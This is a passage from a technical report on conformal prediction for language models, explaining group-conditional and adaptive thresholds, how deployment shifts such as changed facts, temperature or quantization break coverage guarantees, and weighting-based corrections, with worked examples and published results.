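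These results concern guarantees without assumptions. If similar prompts have similar score distributions, a method can approach the right coverage for each prompt as the calibration set grows. The guarantee then depends on that assumption and is no longer exact at a finite sample size.

### Separate calibration for each group

If the groups are known in advance, the developer can use Mondrian calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each group. In the example with easy and hard prompts, this gives thresholds of about 0.36 and 0.585, and coverage is 90 percent in both groups.

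Vovk tested separate calibration on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5 percent. With one threshold for both classes, the error rate averaged 3.6 percent on ordinary email and 9.1 percent on spam over eight random splits. Calibrating the two classes separately brought the averages to 5.1 and 5.2 percent.

Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves a smaller sample for each threshold. With 999 calibration prompts, about 200 would be hard, so the standard deviation of coverage for hard prompts would be 0.02, twice that for a threshold set on all the prompts. Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 examples in a typical group. The developer must also be able to assign a new prompt to its group. If a topic classifier does this, the guarantee covers the prompts it labels as medical, which may include some that aren't medical and miss some that are.

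### Guarantees over a class of functions

Separate calibration becomes difficult when groups overlap or difficulty varies gradually. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a more general method in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. It starts from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α for almost every prompt if and only if

E[ f(X) · (C − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f,

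where C is 1 if the set covers the prompt X and 0 otherwise. Requiring this for every f is impossible in practice, so they require it only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the result is the marginal guarantee. If it contains a function that is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others, the guarantee also holds for medical prompts.

The threshold is now a weighted sum of features of the prompt, such as its length and topic. The method chooses the weights as follows:

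1. Suppose that the new prompt's score is s, and add it to the n calibration scores.
2. Fit the weights to all n + 1 scores using the *pinball loss*. At α = 0.1, a fitted value that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the fit up until about 90 percent of the scores are at or below it.
3. Repeat for other values of s. The threshold is the largest s that is no higher than its own fitted value. (A faster calculation avoids trying every s.)

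The fit treats all n + 1 prompts alike, so by exchangeability the result also holds for the new prompt. The method reduces to the ordinary quantile rule when the only feature is a constant, and to calibrating each group separately when there is one feature for each non-overlapping group.

The guarantee also holds if we reweight the prompts by any non-negative function in the class. In the earlier example, giving hard prompts four times the weight of easy ones makes the two groups equally common, and the single threshold then covers only 78.75 percent. A method whose class includes both groups would keep 90 percent coverage under this or any other change in their proportions, but the guarantee does not extend to groups that the chosen features don't describe.

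*Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applies this approach to language models. Its method filters the claims in a response using a threshold that depends on features of the prompt, and adjusts the claim scores so that it removes fewer claims.

### Thresholds that depend on difficulty

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses the function-class method for sets of sampled answers. Its procedure, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), applies the method to R, the lowest score among a prompt's acceptable answers. For GSM8K, the features are a constant, the average score that a separate verifier model gives to five sampled answers, and the square of that average.

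The guarantee requires exchangeable prompts and covers reweightings by non-negative functions of these features. The feasibility limit on sets of sampled answers also applies.

The table compares CFC against a single threshold and against a version that learns the threshold from the same kind of features but leaves the new prompt out of the fit. The simulation had ten difficulty groups, GSM8K had five, and TriviaQA had two.

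| Data and target coverage | Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 90% | Single threshold | 90.2% | 57.4% | 16.7 |
| | Learned threshold | 90.2% | 84.3% | 15.7 |
| | CFC | 90.3% | 88.7% | 15.5 |
| GSM8K, 90% | Single threshold | 90.4% | 56.4% | 4.4 |
| | Learned threshold | 90.1% | 86.1% | 2.2 |
| | CFC | 90.3% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
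| TriviaQA, 80% | Single threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.4 |
| | Learned threshold | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.7 |
| | CFC | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.7 |

Letting the threshold depend on difficulty greatly improved coverage in the worst group. On the two real datasets, the learned threshold accounted for almost all of the improvement, and the conformal step added little beyond the guarantee. GSM8K was a weak test of whether prediction sets are needed, because a baseline that returned one answer per question had 96.4 percent coverage overall and 86.5 percent in the worst group.

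The table uses the full sets, which the theorem covers. The main real-data results that Ye and colleagues label "CFC" use shortened sets that end at the best accepted answer. On TriviaQA, this reduced coverage to 76.2 percent, below the 80 percent target.

A variant called CFC-PAC lowers α by a safety margin so that coverage meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. The theorem averages over all prompts, so the guarantee is conditional on the calibration set, not on the prompt, although Ye and colleagues call it conditional coverage. The theorem assumes bounded features, a penalty on large weights and, for each prompt, a smooth distribution of R. The proof also treats the prompts as i.i.d. It applies the earlier coverage theorem to the penalized fit, but the penalty changes the condition that theorem depends on (this last point is original analysis). The simulations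 used δ = 0.90, so the stated confidence was only 10 percent.

### Thresholds that depend on the prompt's embedding

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* adapts claim filtering to each prompt without predefined groups. The method represents each prompt by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It trains a small neural network on one part of the data to predict a suitable cut-off from the embedding. On another part, it divides each response's factuality score (the lowest uncertainty score among its false claims) by the predicted cut-off, then sets one threshold on these ratios.

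For example, suppose the network predicts cut-offs of 0.2 for a prompt about a painting and 0.5 for one about an invention. If the threshold on the ratios is 0.9, the filter keeps claims with scores up to 0.18 in the first response and 0.45 in the second.

The theorem requires exchangeable calibration and test prompts, a network trained on separate data, positive predictions and no ties. It guarantees only marginal coverage. A poor network wouldn't invalidate that guarantee, but it could leave coverage just as uneven as a single threshold does, so the evidence for better coverage within categories is experimental.

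The experiments used 300 responses in each of eight categories, such as biographies, landmarks and artworks, and GPT-4o labelled the claims. The target was for 80 percent of responses to have no false claims left. Each cell below gives the result for Mistral 7B, then for Gemma-3 12B. The last column, calculated for this report from the published means and standard deviations, gives the root-mean-square deviation from the target in a single random split.

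| Method | Lowest and highest category averages | Mean deviation of category averages (points) | Deviation in a single split (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 73.3–85.6%; 65.1–87.7% | 3.6; 6.5 | 5.5; 8.4 |
| Adaptive threshold | 79.0–81.5%; 77.7–81.4% | 0.9; 0.9 | 5.8; 5.9 |
| Method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès | 80.5–82.4%; 81.2–82.8% | 1.6; 2.1 | 5.8; 5.8 |
| Separate calibration per category | 79.7–80.8%; 79.3–81.0% | 0.3; 0.5 | 5.0; 4.9 |

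Averaged over 100 splits, the adaptive method brought every category close to the target without using category labels. But a developer has only one calibration set, and the adaptive method's results varied more from split to split. This extra variation cancelled out the improvement for Mistral, but Gemma still showed a clear gain because its results with the single threshold were much more uneven. Some of the variation in every row comes from the small test sets, which had about 90 responses per category.

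The adaptive method mostly shifted the filtering between categories without reducing the total. For Mistral, the single and adaptive thresholds each deleted about 82 percent of the correct claims, leaving fewer than four claims per response on average.

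## Which changes in deployment break a guarantee

Every guarantee described so far requires the new prompts, or at least their pairs of uncertainty score and correctness, to be exchangeable with those in the calibration set. After calibration, users may ask different questions, the right answers may change, or the developer may replace the model. Such a change can break a guarantee only if it alters the distribution that the guarantee depends on.

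### What each guarantee depends on

Participation depends only on the uncertainty scores, and retention depends only on the scores of correct answers. Joint error depends on how many answers are wrong and on the scores of the wrong answers. Selective error depends on both of these and on the scores of the correct answers.

| Change after calibration | Scores U | Labels J | Guarantees at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
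| New mix of prompts | May change | May change | All |
| Changed facts | Stay the same | Change | All except participation |
| Changed model or settings | May change | May change | All |
| Changed evaluator | Stay the same | Change | All except participation |
| Users who adapt to the system | May change | May change | All |

The second row assumes that the model and any documents it searches stay the same.

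A change in deployment can put a guarantee at risk without breaking it. An entirely new set of questions can leave the pairs unchanged, as the earlier example of geography and history questions showed. Whether a guarantee still holds can also depend on the direction of the change. If every new score were 0.1 lower than it would have been in calibration, the scores would no longer be exchangeable, but the system would answer more often, so participation would still meet its lower limit. Selective error might get worse, because some of the extra answers could be wrong.

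### A new mix of prompts

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of prompts that leaves the correct answers to given prompts unchanged. Suppose a system with a fixed threshold answers 80 percent of easy questions and gets 5 percent of those answers wrong. It answers 40 percent of hard questions and gets 30 percent of those answers wrong. Easy questions make up 90 percent of the questions in calibration but only half in deployment.

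| Per 1,000 questions | 90% easy, 10% hard | 50% easy, 50% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to easy questions (wrong) | 720 (36) | 400 (20) |
| Answers to hard questions (wrong) | 40 (12) | 200 (60) |
| All answers (wrong) | 760 (48) | 600 (80) |
| Joint error | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| Selective error | 6.3% | 13.3% |

Selective error more than doubles, although the system treats each type of question exactly as before. Abstention offsets part of the shift because the system abstains more often on hard questions than on easy ones, which lowers participation from 76 to 60 percent. Retention can also fall. If the model answers 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones correctly, retention drops from 83 to 74 percent.

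A small shift can have a large effect on selective error when the system rarely answers. Suppose it answers 10 percent of questions and gets 5 percent of those answers wrong. Then 5 percent of the traffic switches to questions about a popular misconception, which the model always answers wrongly with a low uncertainty score. Joint error rises from 0.5 to about 5.5 percent, an increase no larger than the share of traffic that changed. But the system now gives 145 answers per 1,000 questions, and about 55 of them are wrong, so selective error rises from 5 to 38 percent.

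### Lower accuracy and changed facts

A model may know fewer of the answers on a new topic even though its scores separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose the system accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the model answers 70 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, the system accepts 560 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so about 90 percent of accepted answers are correct. If accuracy falls to 30 percent and nothing else changes, the system accepts 240 correct answers and 140 wrong ones, so only 63 percent are correct. A guarantee on the share of correct answers retained would still hold, because that share is 80 percent in both cases, but the error rate among accepted answers would rise from about 10 percent to 37 percent.

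Changed facts have a different effect from a fall in accuracy. When a country elects a new president, a model that hasn't been updated still gives the old president's name with the same uncertainty score, so an answer that was correct in calibration is now wrong. The table compares the two changes, starting from the same calibration figures. In the third column, 10 percent of the correct answers become outdated, regardless of their scores. In the last column, the same number become outdated, but all of them are answers the system had accepted.

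| | Calibration | Accuracy falls to 30% | Facts change at random | Facts change only for accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 62% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Retention | 80% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Joint error | 6.0% | 14.0% | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| Selective error | 9.7% | 36.8% | 18.7% | 21.0% |

The last column may be the more realistic of the two on changed facts, since models are often confident about facts that were well known when they were trained. A developer could notice the fall in participation in the second column without collecting new labels, but couldn't detect changed facts this way because the scores stay the same. Rerunning the old calibration questions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because their reference answers are as outdated as the model's.

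### Changed evaluators, models and users

A new evaluator, like changed facts, changes some labels in the pairs but leaves the scores the same. If a stricter evaluator rejects 10 percent of the answers that the old one judged correct, regardless of their scores, the third column shows the results. Nothing has changed for the user, however, so whether the guarantee has failed depends on which evaluator the developer's promise was based on.

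A new model, system prompt or document index can change both the scores and the labels, although the chattier system prompt in the earlier example changed only the scores.

Users can also change their prompts in response to the system. Suppose that, in the mix with 90 percent easy questions, a user who gets no answer rewords the question up to twice, and that each wording is accepted independently, with the same acceptance and error rates as before. The system then answers 99.2 percent of easy questions (1 − 0.2³) and 78.4 percent of hard ones (1 − 0.6³). The share of questions that end in a wrong answer rises from 4.8 to 6.8 percent, and selective error rises from 6.3 to 7.0 percent. Someone who searched for wrong answers with low scores could push selective error much higher.

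When users reword questions that went unanswered, the prompts depend on the threshold, so recalibrating once may not be enough. If the developer recalibrates on the reworded prompts and lowers the threshold, users will get fewer answers and may reword their questions even more.

### What random re-splitting can test

In most experiments on conformal methods, researchers shuffle a benchmark, calibrate on one part, test on another, and repeat this many times. *API Is Enough* (2024), which covers models that don't reveal their internal probabilities, used half of each dataset for calibration, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing in each trial. Wang and colleagues tested COIN on 100 splits, with half of the data used for calibration. Xu and colleagues also used random splits.

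Shuffling the benchmark questions makes them exchangeable, so an error rate within its limit is evidence that the mathematics and code are correct, but not that users' questions will resemble the benchmark. A benchmark of only geography questions would give equally good results even if users were going to ask about medicine.

Re-splitting is still useful for comparing uncertainty scores and measuring how much results vary between calibration sets. Wang and colleagues also used it to test COIN with only a tenth of the data for calibration, and the average error stayed within the target. But more splits provide no information about questions outside the dataset. If a model answers 70 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error of that figure is about 1.4 percentage points, however many times someone re-splits the data.

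A distribution shift can't explain a failure under random re-splitting, so such a failure is more informative than a success. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested a method based on the Clopper–Pearson bound on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. The target was a selective error of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the error should have exceeded 10 percent in at most 5 percent of trials. Over 500 random splits, the test error exceeded it in 9 to 11 percent of trials, depending on the model.

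The paper attributes the violations to the small calibration set, which makes the bound loose, but a looser bound should make violations rarer. Two other causes are more likely (this explanation is original analysis). The method picks the largest passing threshold from 100 candidates without correcting for the number of attempts. The test set also has only about 586 questions, so its error rate can exceed 10 percent by chance even when the true selective error doesn't.

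### Tests across subjects and levels of difficulty

To test the deployment assumption, researchers have to make the calibration and test data differ on purpose. Kumar, Lu and colleagues did this early on in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023). Their method returned sets of answer options, and they examined whether a threshold calibrated on one subject would also work for questions about another. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) studied the same problem using 17 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For some pairs of subjects, the sets from standard conformal prediction included the right answer less often than intended.

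Other tests change the difficulty of the questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) used MedLFQA, a set of medical questions with long answers. It ranked the responses by an automatic factuality score, then put the easier questions in the calibration pool and those more prone to false claims in the test pool. Coverage was too low in some risk groups and too high in others. A change in labelling can't explain this, because the labelling procedure stayed the same.

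The study of ARC Challenge also changed the mix of difficulty levels between calibration and testing. With a single threshold for all questions, the error exceeded its limit in up to 47 percent of trials, compared with about 10 percent on random splits. The study first defined difficulty by the same uncertainty score that it used for abstention, so the "hard" questions were those with high scores. The single threshold still failed when the difficulty ratings were based on another model's scores.

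Filtering the calibration set can also create a mismatch. As the discussion of *ConU* showed, dropping the calibration questions for which the model sampled no acceptable answer leaves a set that no longer represents new questions. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) therefore keeps these questions and warns that dropping them can be especially harmful when calibration and test questions come from different domains.

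### An audit of inference settings

The most detailed test of a changed process comes from Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They kept the trained models, prompts and questions the same and changed only two settings:

- *Quantization* stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. The audit used 16-bit numbers (fp16), 8-bit numbers (int8) and a 4-bit format called nf4.
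- *Temperature* controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. The audit used 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with up to about seven billion parameters under 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature. They used four datasets with a fixed list of possible answers. For each question, the method returned a set of answers that should contain the right one with probability 0.90. In the main experiment, deployment always used nf4, a 4-bit format, at a temperature of 0.5. Calibration used either the same settings or one of the other 11 combinations.

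The table gives average coverage over the eight models. "Worst mismatch" means each model's lowest coverage among the 11 mismatched calibrations. The averages for MobileActions are calculated from the published results for each model.

| Dataset | Same settings | Average mismatch | Worst mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
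| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

Coverage stayed near the target on every dataset when the settings matched. With mismatched settings, it dropped most on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. It stayed near the target on average only for MobileActions, which asks the model to choose a function on a phone. Even there, coverage fell below 0.90 for six of the eight models under the worst mismatch.

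Some mismatches raised coverage. On DBpedia-14, a text classification task, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage rose from 0.908 with matched settings to an average of 0.946 with mismatched ones, while Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 0.900 to an average of 0.795. So a developer can't assume that a change harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

Lowering the temperature after setting a threshold can reduce coverage. Suppose a question has four options, each a single token. At a temperature of 2, the model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three, including the right one, 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises these probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives that wrong option 0.84 and the others about 0.05 each. An option's score is one minus its probability, so the right option's score rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A threshold of 0.9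 set at the higher temperature would now exclude it.

The set sizes are consistent with this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, the sets contained an average of 7.1 options with matched settings, 4.0 with an average mismatch and 2.6 with the worst mismatch. The matched sets weren't very informative, since they included most of the options.

The same change would have a different effect on a system that abstains. Suppose its uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the option it chooses. In the example, the wrong answer's score falls from 0.60 to 0.16, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would withhold the answer at the higher temperature and give it at the lower one. Participation would rise, and selective error could rise with it. This is an inference from how the scores work, since Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test abstention.

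The audit doesn't fully separate the effects of temperature and quantization. When deployment stayed at a temperature of 0.5 and results were averaged over the three quantization levels, coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.906 with matched settings and averaged 0.648 with mismatched ones, almost the same as before. When deployment stayed at nf4 and the temperature varied, the figures were 0.901 and 0.842. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either setting can cause a failure on its own. But under their definition of a mismatch, the calibration settings still varied in both temperature and quantization. For any one deployment setting, nine of the 11 mismatched calibrations used a different temperature, and only two differed in quantization alone. The averages are therefore stronger evidence about temperature than about quantization.

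The worst results come from combinations of calibration and deployment settings that a careful developer could avoid. Few developers would have a reason to calibrate at a temperature of 2 and deploy at 0.5. If the score is based on the model's probabilities, a developer can always compute it at one fixed temperature, even if the system samples its answers at another. Quantization is harder to work around because it changes the model's calculations.

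A method whose error is well below its limit can stay within that limit after some changes in deployment. The study of ARC Challenge reports that its own method, which sets separate thresholds for groups of questions, remained robust when the models were quantized. Without any shift, that method had a selective error of 1.8 percent for Qwen3-4B, far below the 10 percent limit, but it answered 48 percent of questions, compared with 85 percent for a single threshold.

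### Mismatched calibration claims and distractors

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tests methods that filter the claims in a response. The first experiment compared two calibration sets for responses written by Qwen3-4B. One had 50 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand, with claims written by GPT-4. The other had 50 random queries from the same dataset as the test queries, with claims written by Qwen3-4B. The experiment covered biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions.

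With the GPT-4 claims, the share of responses free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest for mathematics. Some scores that measure whether a reference text supports a claim seemed robust to the change, but the filter then deleted many more true claims. The same scores behaved differently when Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M wrote and scored the claims, so their apparent robustness may not hold for other models.

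The evaluator changed along with the model that wrote the claims, since people labelled the GPT-4 claims and GPT-5 nano labelled the others. Chance may also explain small shortfalls. With 50 calibration examples and a 90 percent target, the success rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points between calibration sets, even if all the data are exchangeable. The large drop for mathematics is therefore better evidence of a shift than a shortfall of a few points is.

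The second experiment replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in each test response with distractors, which are false claims designed to look plausible. GPT-5 nano wrote each distractor using the query and its reference text. The researchers kept a distractor only if the model judged that it might have made the claim itself. The calibration responses had no distractors.

As the share of distractors rose, the share of responses free of false claims dropped sharply, to below the target. A response fails if even one distractor gets through the filter. Suppose 90 percent of responses would otherwise pass, and the experimenter replaces two of the 20 true claims in each response with distractors. If each distractor has an independent 20 percent chance of getting through, 0.9 × 0.8², or about 58 percent, of responses will pass.

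This is a stress test because the distractors were selected to be hard to detect. It shows that the filter can fail when false claims become more common or more convincing, but it does not measure how often that happens in practice.

A third experiment also added distractors to the calibration responses and kept their share in the test responses at 25 percent. When the calibration share was only 10 percent, the results were still far below the target. They rose to the target once the share was large enough, because calibration then included the same kind of false claims as the test. But the stricter threshold left many more responses empty, and empty responses count as correct.

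## Corrections for distribution shift and what each assumes

A developer who expects deployment questions to differ from the calibration questions can reweight the calibration questions, accept a weaker guarantee, adjust the threshold as feedback arrives, or monitor the scores for signs of a shift. In place of exchangeability, each approach needs some information about the new questions.

### Weighting by the density ratio

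Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration prompts that are more common in deployment. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = (probability of prompt x in deployment) / (probability of prompt x in calibration).

For a new prompt x, let W = w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x). The i-th calibration score gets weight w(Xᵢ)/W, and an extra score of infinity gets the new prompt's weight, w(x)/W. This extra score plays the same role as the "+ 1" in the ordinary rule. The threshold τ(x) is the smallest score for which the weights of all scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary quantile rule.

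The rank argument works because, if we know the n + 1 prompts but not their order, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each prompt's probability of being the new one is instead proportional to its weight w, a property Tibshirani and colleagues call *weighted exchangeability*. Suppose easy prompts make up 80 percent of calibration and 50 percent of deployment, so that w is 0.625 for easy prompts and 2.5 for hard ones. We draw one calibration prompt and one new prompt, and learn only that one is easy and the other is hard. The probability of drawing an easy calibration prompt and a hard new one is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The hard prompt is therefore four times as likely to be the new one, which matches the ratio of 2.5 to 0.625.

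We can apply the weights to the earlier example of sampled answer sets, where R is the lowest score among a prompt's acceptable answers. R was uniform between 0 and 0.4 for easy prompts and between 0 and 0.65 for hard ones. The unweighted threshold of 0.39 covered 90 percent of prompts in the old mix but only 78.75 percent in an even mix. Suppose the calibration set has 80 easy prompts and 20 hard ones, and the new prompt is hard:

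1. The easy prompts have a total weight of 80 × 0.625 = 50, and the hard ones have 20 × 2.5 = 50. The new prompt adds 2.5, which makes 102.5.
2. The scores at or below τ need a total weight of at least 0.9 × 102.5 = 92.25.
3. The easy prompts supply 50 of this. The other 42.25 takes 17 hard prompts, so τ is the 17th smallest R among the hard prompts (as long as that value is above 0.4, which it nearly always is).

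With a very large calibration set, τ approaches 0.52, which covers all the easy prompts and 80 percent of the hard ones. The weights therefore restore 90 percent coverage on average across the new mix, but not for the hard prompts alone.

Unequal weights also make the threshold less stable. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the calibration weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 100²/156.25 = 64, so the threshold from these 100 prompts is about as stable as one from 64 equally weighted prompts.

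### Where the ratio comes from

The guarantee is exact if the developer knows the ratio up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the developer can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. If the classifier gives a prompt probability p of being new, its estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This requires no labels for the new prompts, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the estimate. If the developer in the example assumes an even mix but 80 percent of the new prompts are hard, a threshold of 0.52 covers only 84 percent.

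Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features each. They created a shift by resampling the test data, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. With a 90 percent target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the shifted test points. Weighting raised this to 90.8 percent with the true ratio of test to training densities and 91.0 percent with estimated ratios. One of the two classifiers used to estimate the ratios, a random forest, sometimes gave a point a probability of 1 of coming from the shifted data. That would have made the point's weight infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

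The method also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of prompt in deployment has some chance of appearing in calibration. *KMM-CP* (2026), which estimates the weights by matching the two samples, makes the same assumption. If medical questions never occur in calibration, no weighting of the other questions can represent them. Questions that are rare in calibration cause a milder problem. Suppose a new prompt has a weight of 50 and the calibration weights add up to 100. A third of the total weight is then at infinity, so τ is infinite and the system returns every sampled answer.

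The last requirement is that the distribution of scores and labels for a given prompt stays the same. If facts change or the developer replaces the model, but users ask the same questions, every ratio is 1 and weighting has no effect.

The weights also restore the retention guarantee (this extension is original analysis). Under covariate shift, the model's chance of answering a given prompt correctly stays the same. Among correctly answered prompts, the ratio of new to old probabilities is therefore w(x) times a constant, which cancels out in the weights, so the developer can apply the weighted rule to the correct calibration answers alone.

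A developer who doesn't know the ratio but does know which groups of prompts might become more or less common can use group-dependent thresholds, like those in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. These thresholds need no weights because their guarantee covers any change in the mix of groups.

### Selective error under an unknown shift

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants to limit selective error in deployment and answer at least a set share of questions. Their procedure either certifies a threshold for both goals or refuses. They prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no procedure can do this for every possible shift, however large the samples.

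The following original example gives the intuition. Suppose the model is wrong on half of all prompts, in a pattern that neither the prompts nor the scores reveal, and no prompt appears twice. In one case, deployment has the same distribution as calibration. In the other, deployment includes only prompts the model gets wrong, each twice as likely as before. The labelled calibration prompts and unlabelled deployment prompts look the same in both cases, but the deployment error rate is 50 percent in the first and 100 percent in the second.

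With more information, certification is possible but can be rare. In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' procedure certified a threshold in 583 when it had the true ratios. When it estimated them for groups of prompts defined in advance, it certified a threshold in only eight. None of these certificates was violated. A simpler method that treated estimates as exact violated its limits by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings. In a test on real data, the labelled questions came from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia, and the new ones from NewsQA, which is based on news articles. The procedure certified no threshold in this test.

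### Fixed weights and total variation distance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach, which doesn't require covariate shift or a density ratio. The developer gives each calibration question a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and the new question has a weight of 1. The threshold is again a weighted quantile. If Z is the list of n + 1 questions and Zⁱ is the same list with question i and the new question swapped, then

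coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

To derive the bound, we pick one of the n + 1 questions at random, with probability equal to its normalized weight. The chosen question's score is at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α, by the definition of that quantile. Putting the new question in the place of question i can change this probability by at most TV(Z, Zⁱ). Averaging over the choice of question gives the sum in the bound.

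If the questions are independent, TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of question i and the new question. Suppose the calibration questions all have the same distribution, the new question's distribution is 0.03 away from theirs, and the weights are equal. The bound then guarantees coverage of about 0.84. In this simple case, a direct argument guarantees at least 0.87, because for any fixed threshold the new distribution can lower coverage by at most 0.03.

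The bound is more useful when the distribution has been changing throughout calibration. Suppose there are 1,000 independent calibration questions and the most recent has a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. The table gives the guaranteed coverage for a 90 percent target:

| Change | Equal weights | Weights that favour recent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.0001 in total variation distance per question | 0.80 | 0.88 |
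| Sudden change 200 questions ago | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Sudden change 500 questions ago | 0.40 | 0.89 |

In the second and third rows, the old distribution can differ completely from the new one. Favouring recent questions reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 200. Setting every weight to zero would eliminate the loss of coverage but make the threshold infinite.

Barber and colleagues tested such weights on records of electricity prices and demand in Australia from 1996 to 1999. With a 90 percent target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 percent of outcomes, and the weighted version covered 89.0 percent. When they shuffled the records, the ordinary method covered 89.9 percent, so a test on randomly shuffled data would not have revealed the low coverage.

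Developers seldom know the distances in the bound. Estimating them for score-label pairs requires labels from deployment, and even with labels, the distance between two complicated distributions is hard to estimate from small samples. By the data-processing inequality, developers can compare scores instead of whole questions, and a deployed system can observe its own uncertainty scores. But a developer who has enough recent scores to estimate the distance could recalibrate participation on them instead. A rough idea of the change, such as gradual drift, isn't enough to calculate the guaranteed coverage, but Barber and colleagues suggest that it is often enough to choose sensible weights.

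*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from coverage to the expected value of a loss, such as joint error. For a loss between 0 and 1 that never falls as the threshold rises, the limit increases by the same weighted sum. In the drift example, a joint error limit of 5 percent would become 7 percent. A developer who doesn't know the rate of drift doesn't know the size of this increase either.

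### Versions for language models

Density ratios are hard to estimate for text because prompts vary in so many ways. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* therefore compares embeddings of prompts. Its method, DS-CP, has three steps:

1. Collect a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new domain, and represent these and the calibration prompts by embeddings.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and use it to estimate a weight for each calibration prompt.
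3. Compute a weighted quantile, but replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest calibration weight.

The algorithm compares the calibration prompts with the whole batch and sets one threshold for it, although the abstract describes the weights as based on closeness to the test prompt. The third step keeps an unusual new prompt from making the threshold infinite. But if that prompt's true weight is larger than every calibration weight, the threshold can be too low, so the exact guarantee of weighted conformal prediction no longer applies, even with perfect estimates of the ratio.

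DS-CP instead has a bound like that of Barber and colleagues, with a weighted sum of unknown total variation distances between lists of scores. A further theorem assumes that the scores are independent given their embeddings, and that any two score distributions differ by at most L times the distance between their embeddings. Coverage then falls by at most 2L times the weighted average distance to the new prompt. With L = 0.1, an average distance of 0.5 and a 90 percent target, the guaranteed coverage would be 80 percent. L is also unknown in practice.

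The experiments used 16 open models and all 272 ways of calibrating on one of the 17 MMLU subjects and testing on another. Under standard conformal prediction, median coverage was below the 90 percent target for several models. DS-CP raised the median for every model and made shortfalls less common, but didn't eliminate them. Coverage improved most where standard coverage was worst, which suggests that the weights did more than enlarge every set equally. DS-CP's sets were somewhat larger than the standard ones. The study compared DS-CP mainly with standard conformal prediction, not with other corrections for shift.

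*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* estimates ratios from a few features, such as the lengths of the prompt and response and a summary of factuality scores, rather than from whole prompts. It then resamples the calibration set according to these ratios. In a test on medical questions with a deliberate shift in difficulty, the correction reduced the effect of the shift. The correction assumes that responses with the same features have the same distribution of scores before and after the shift.

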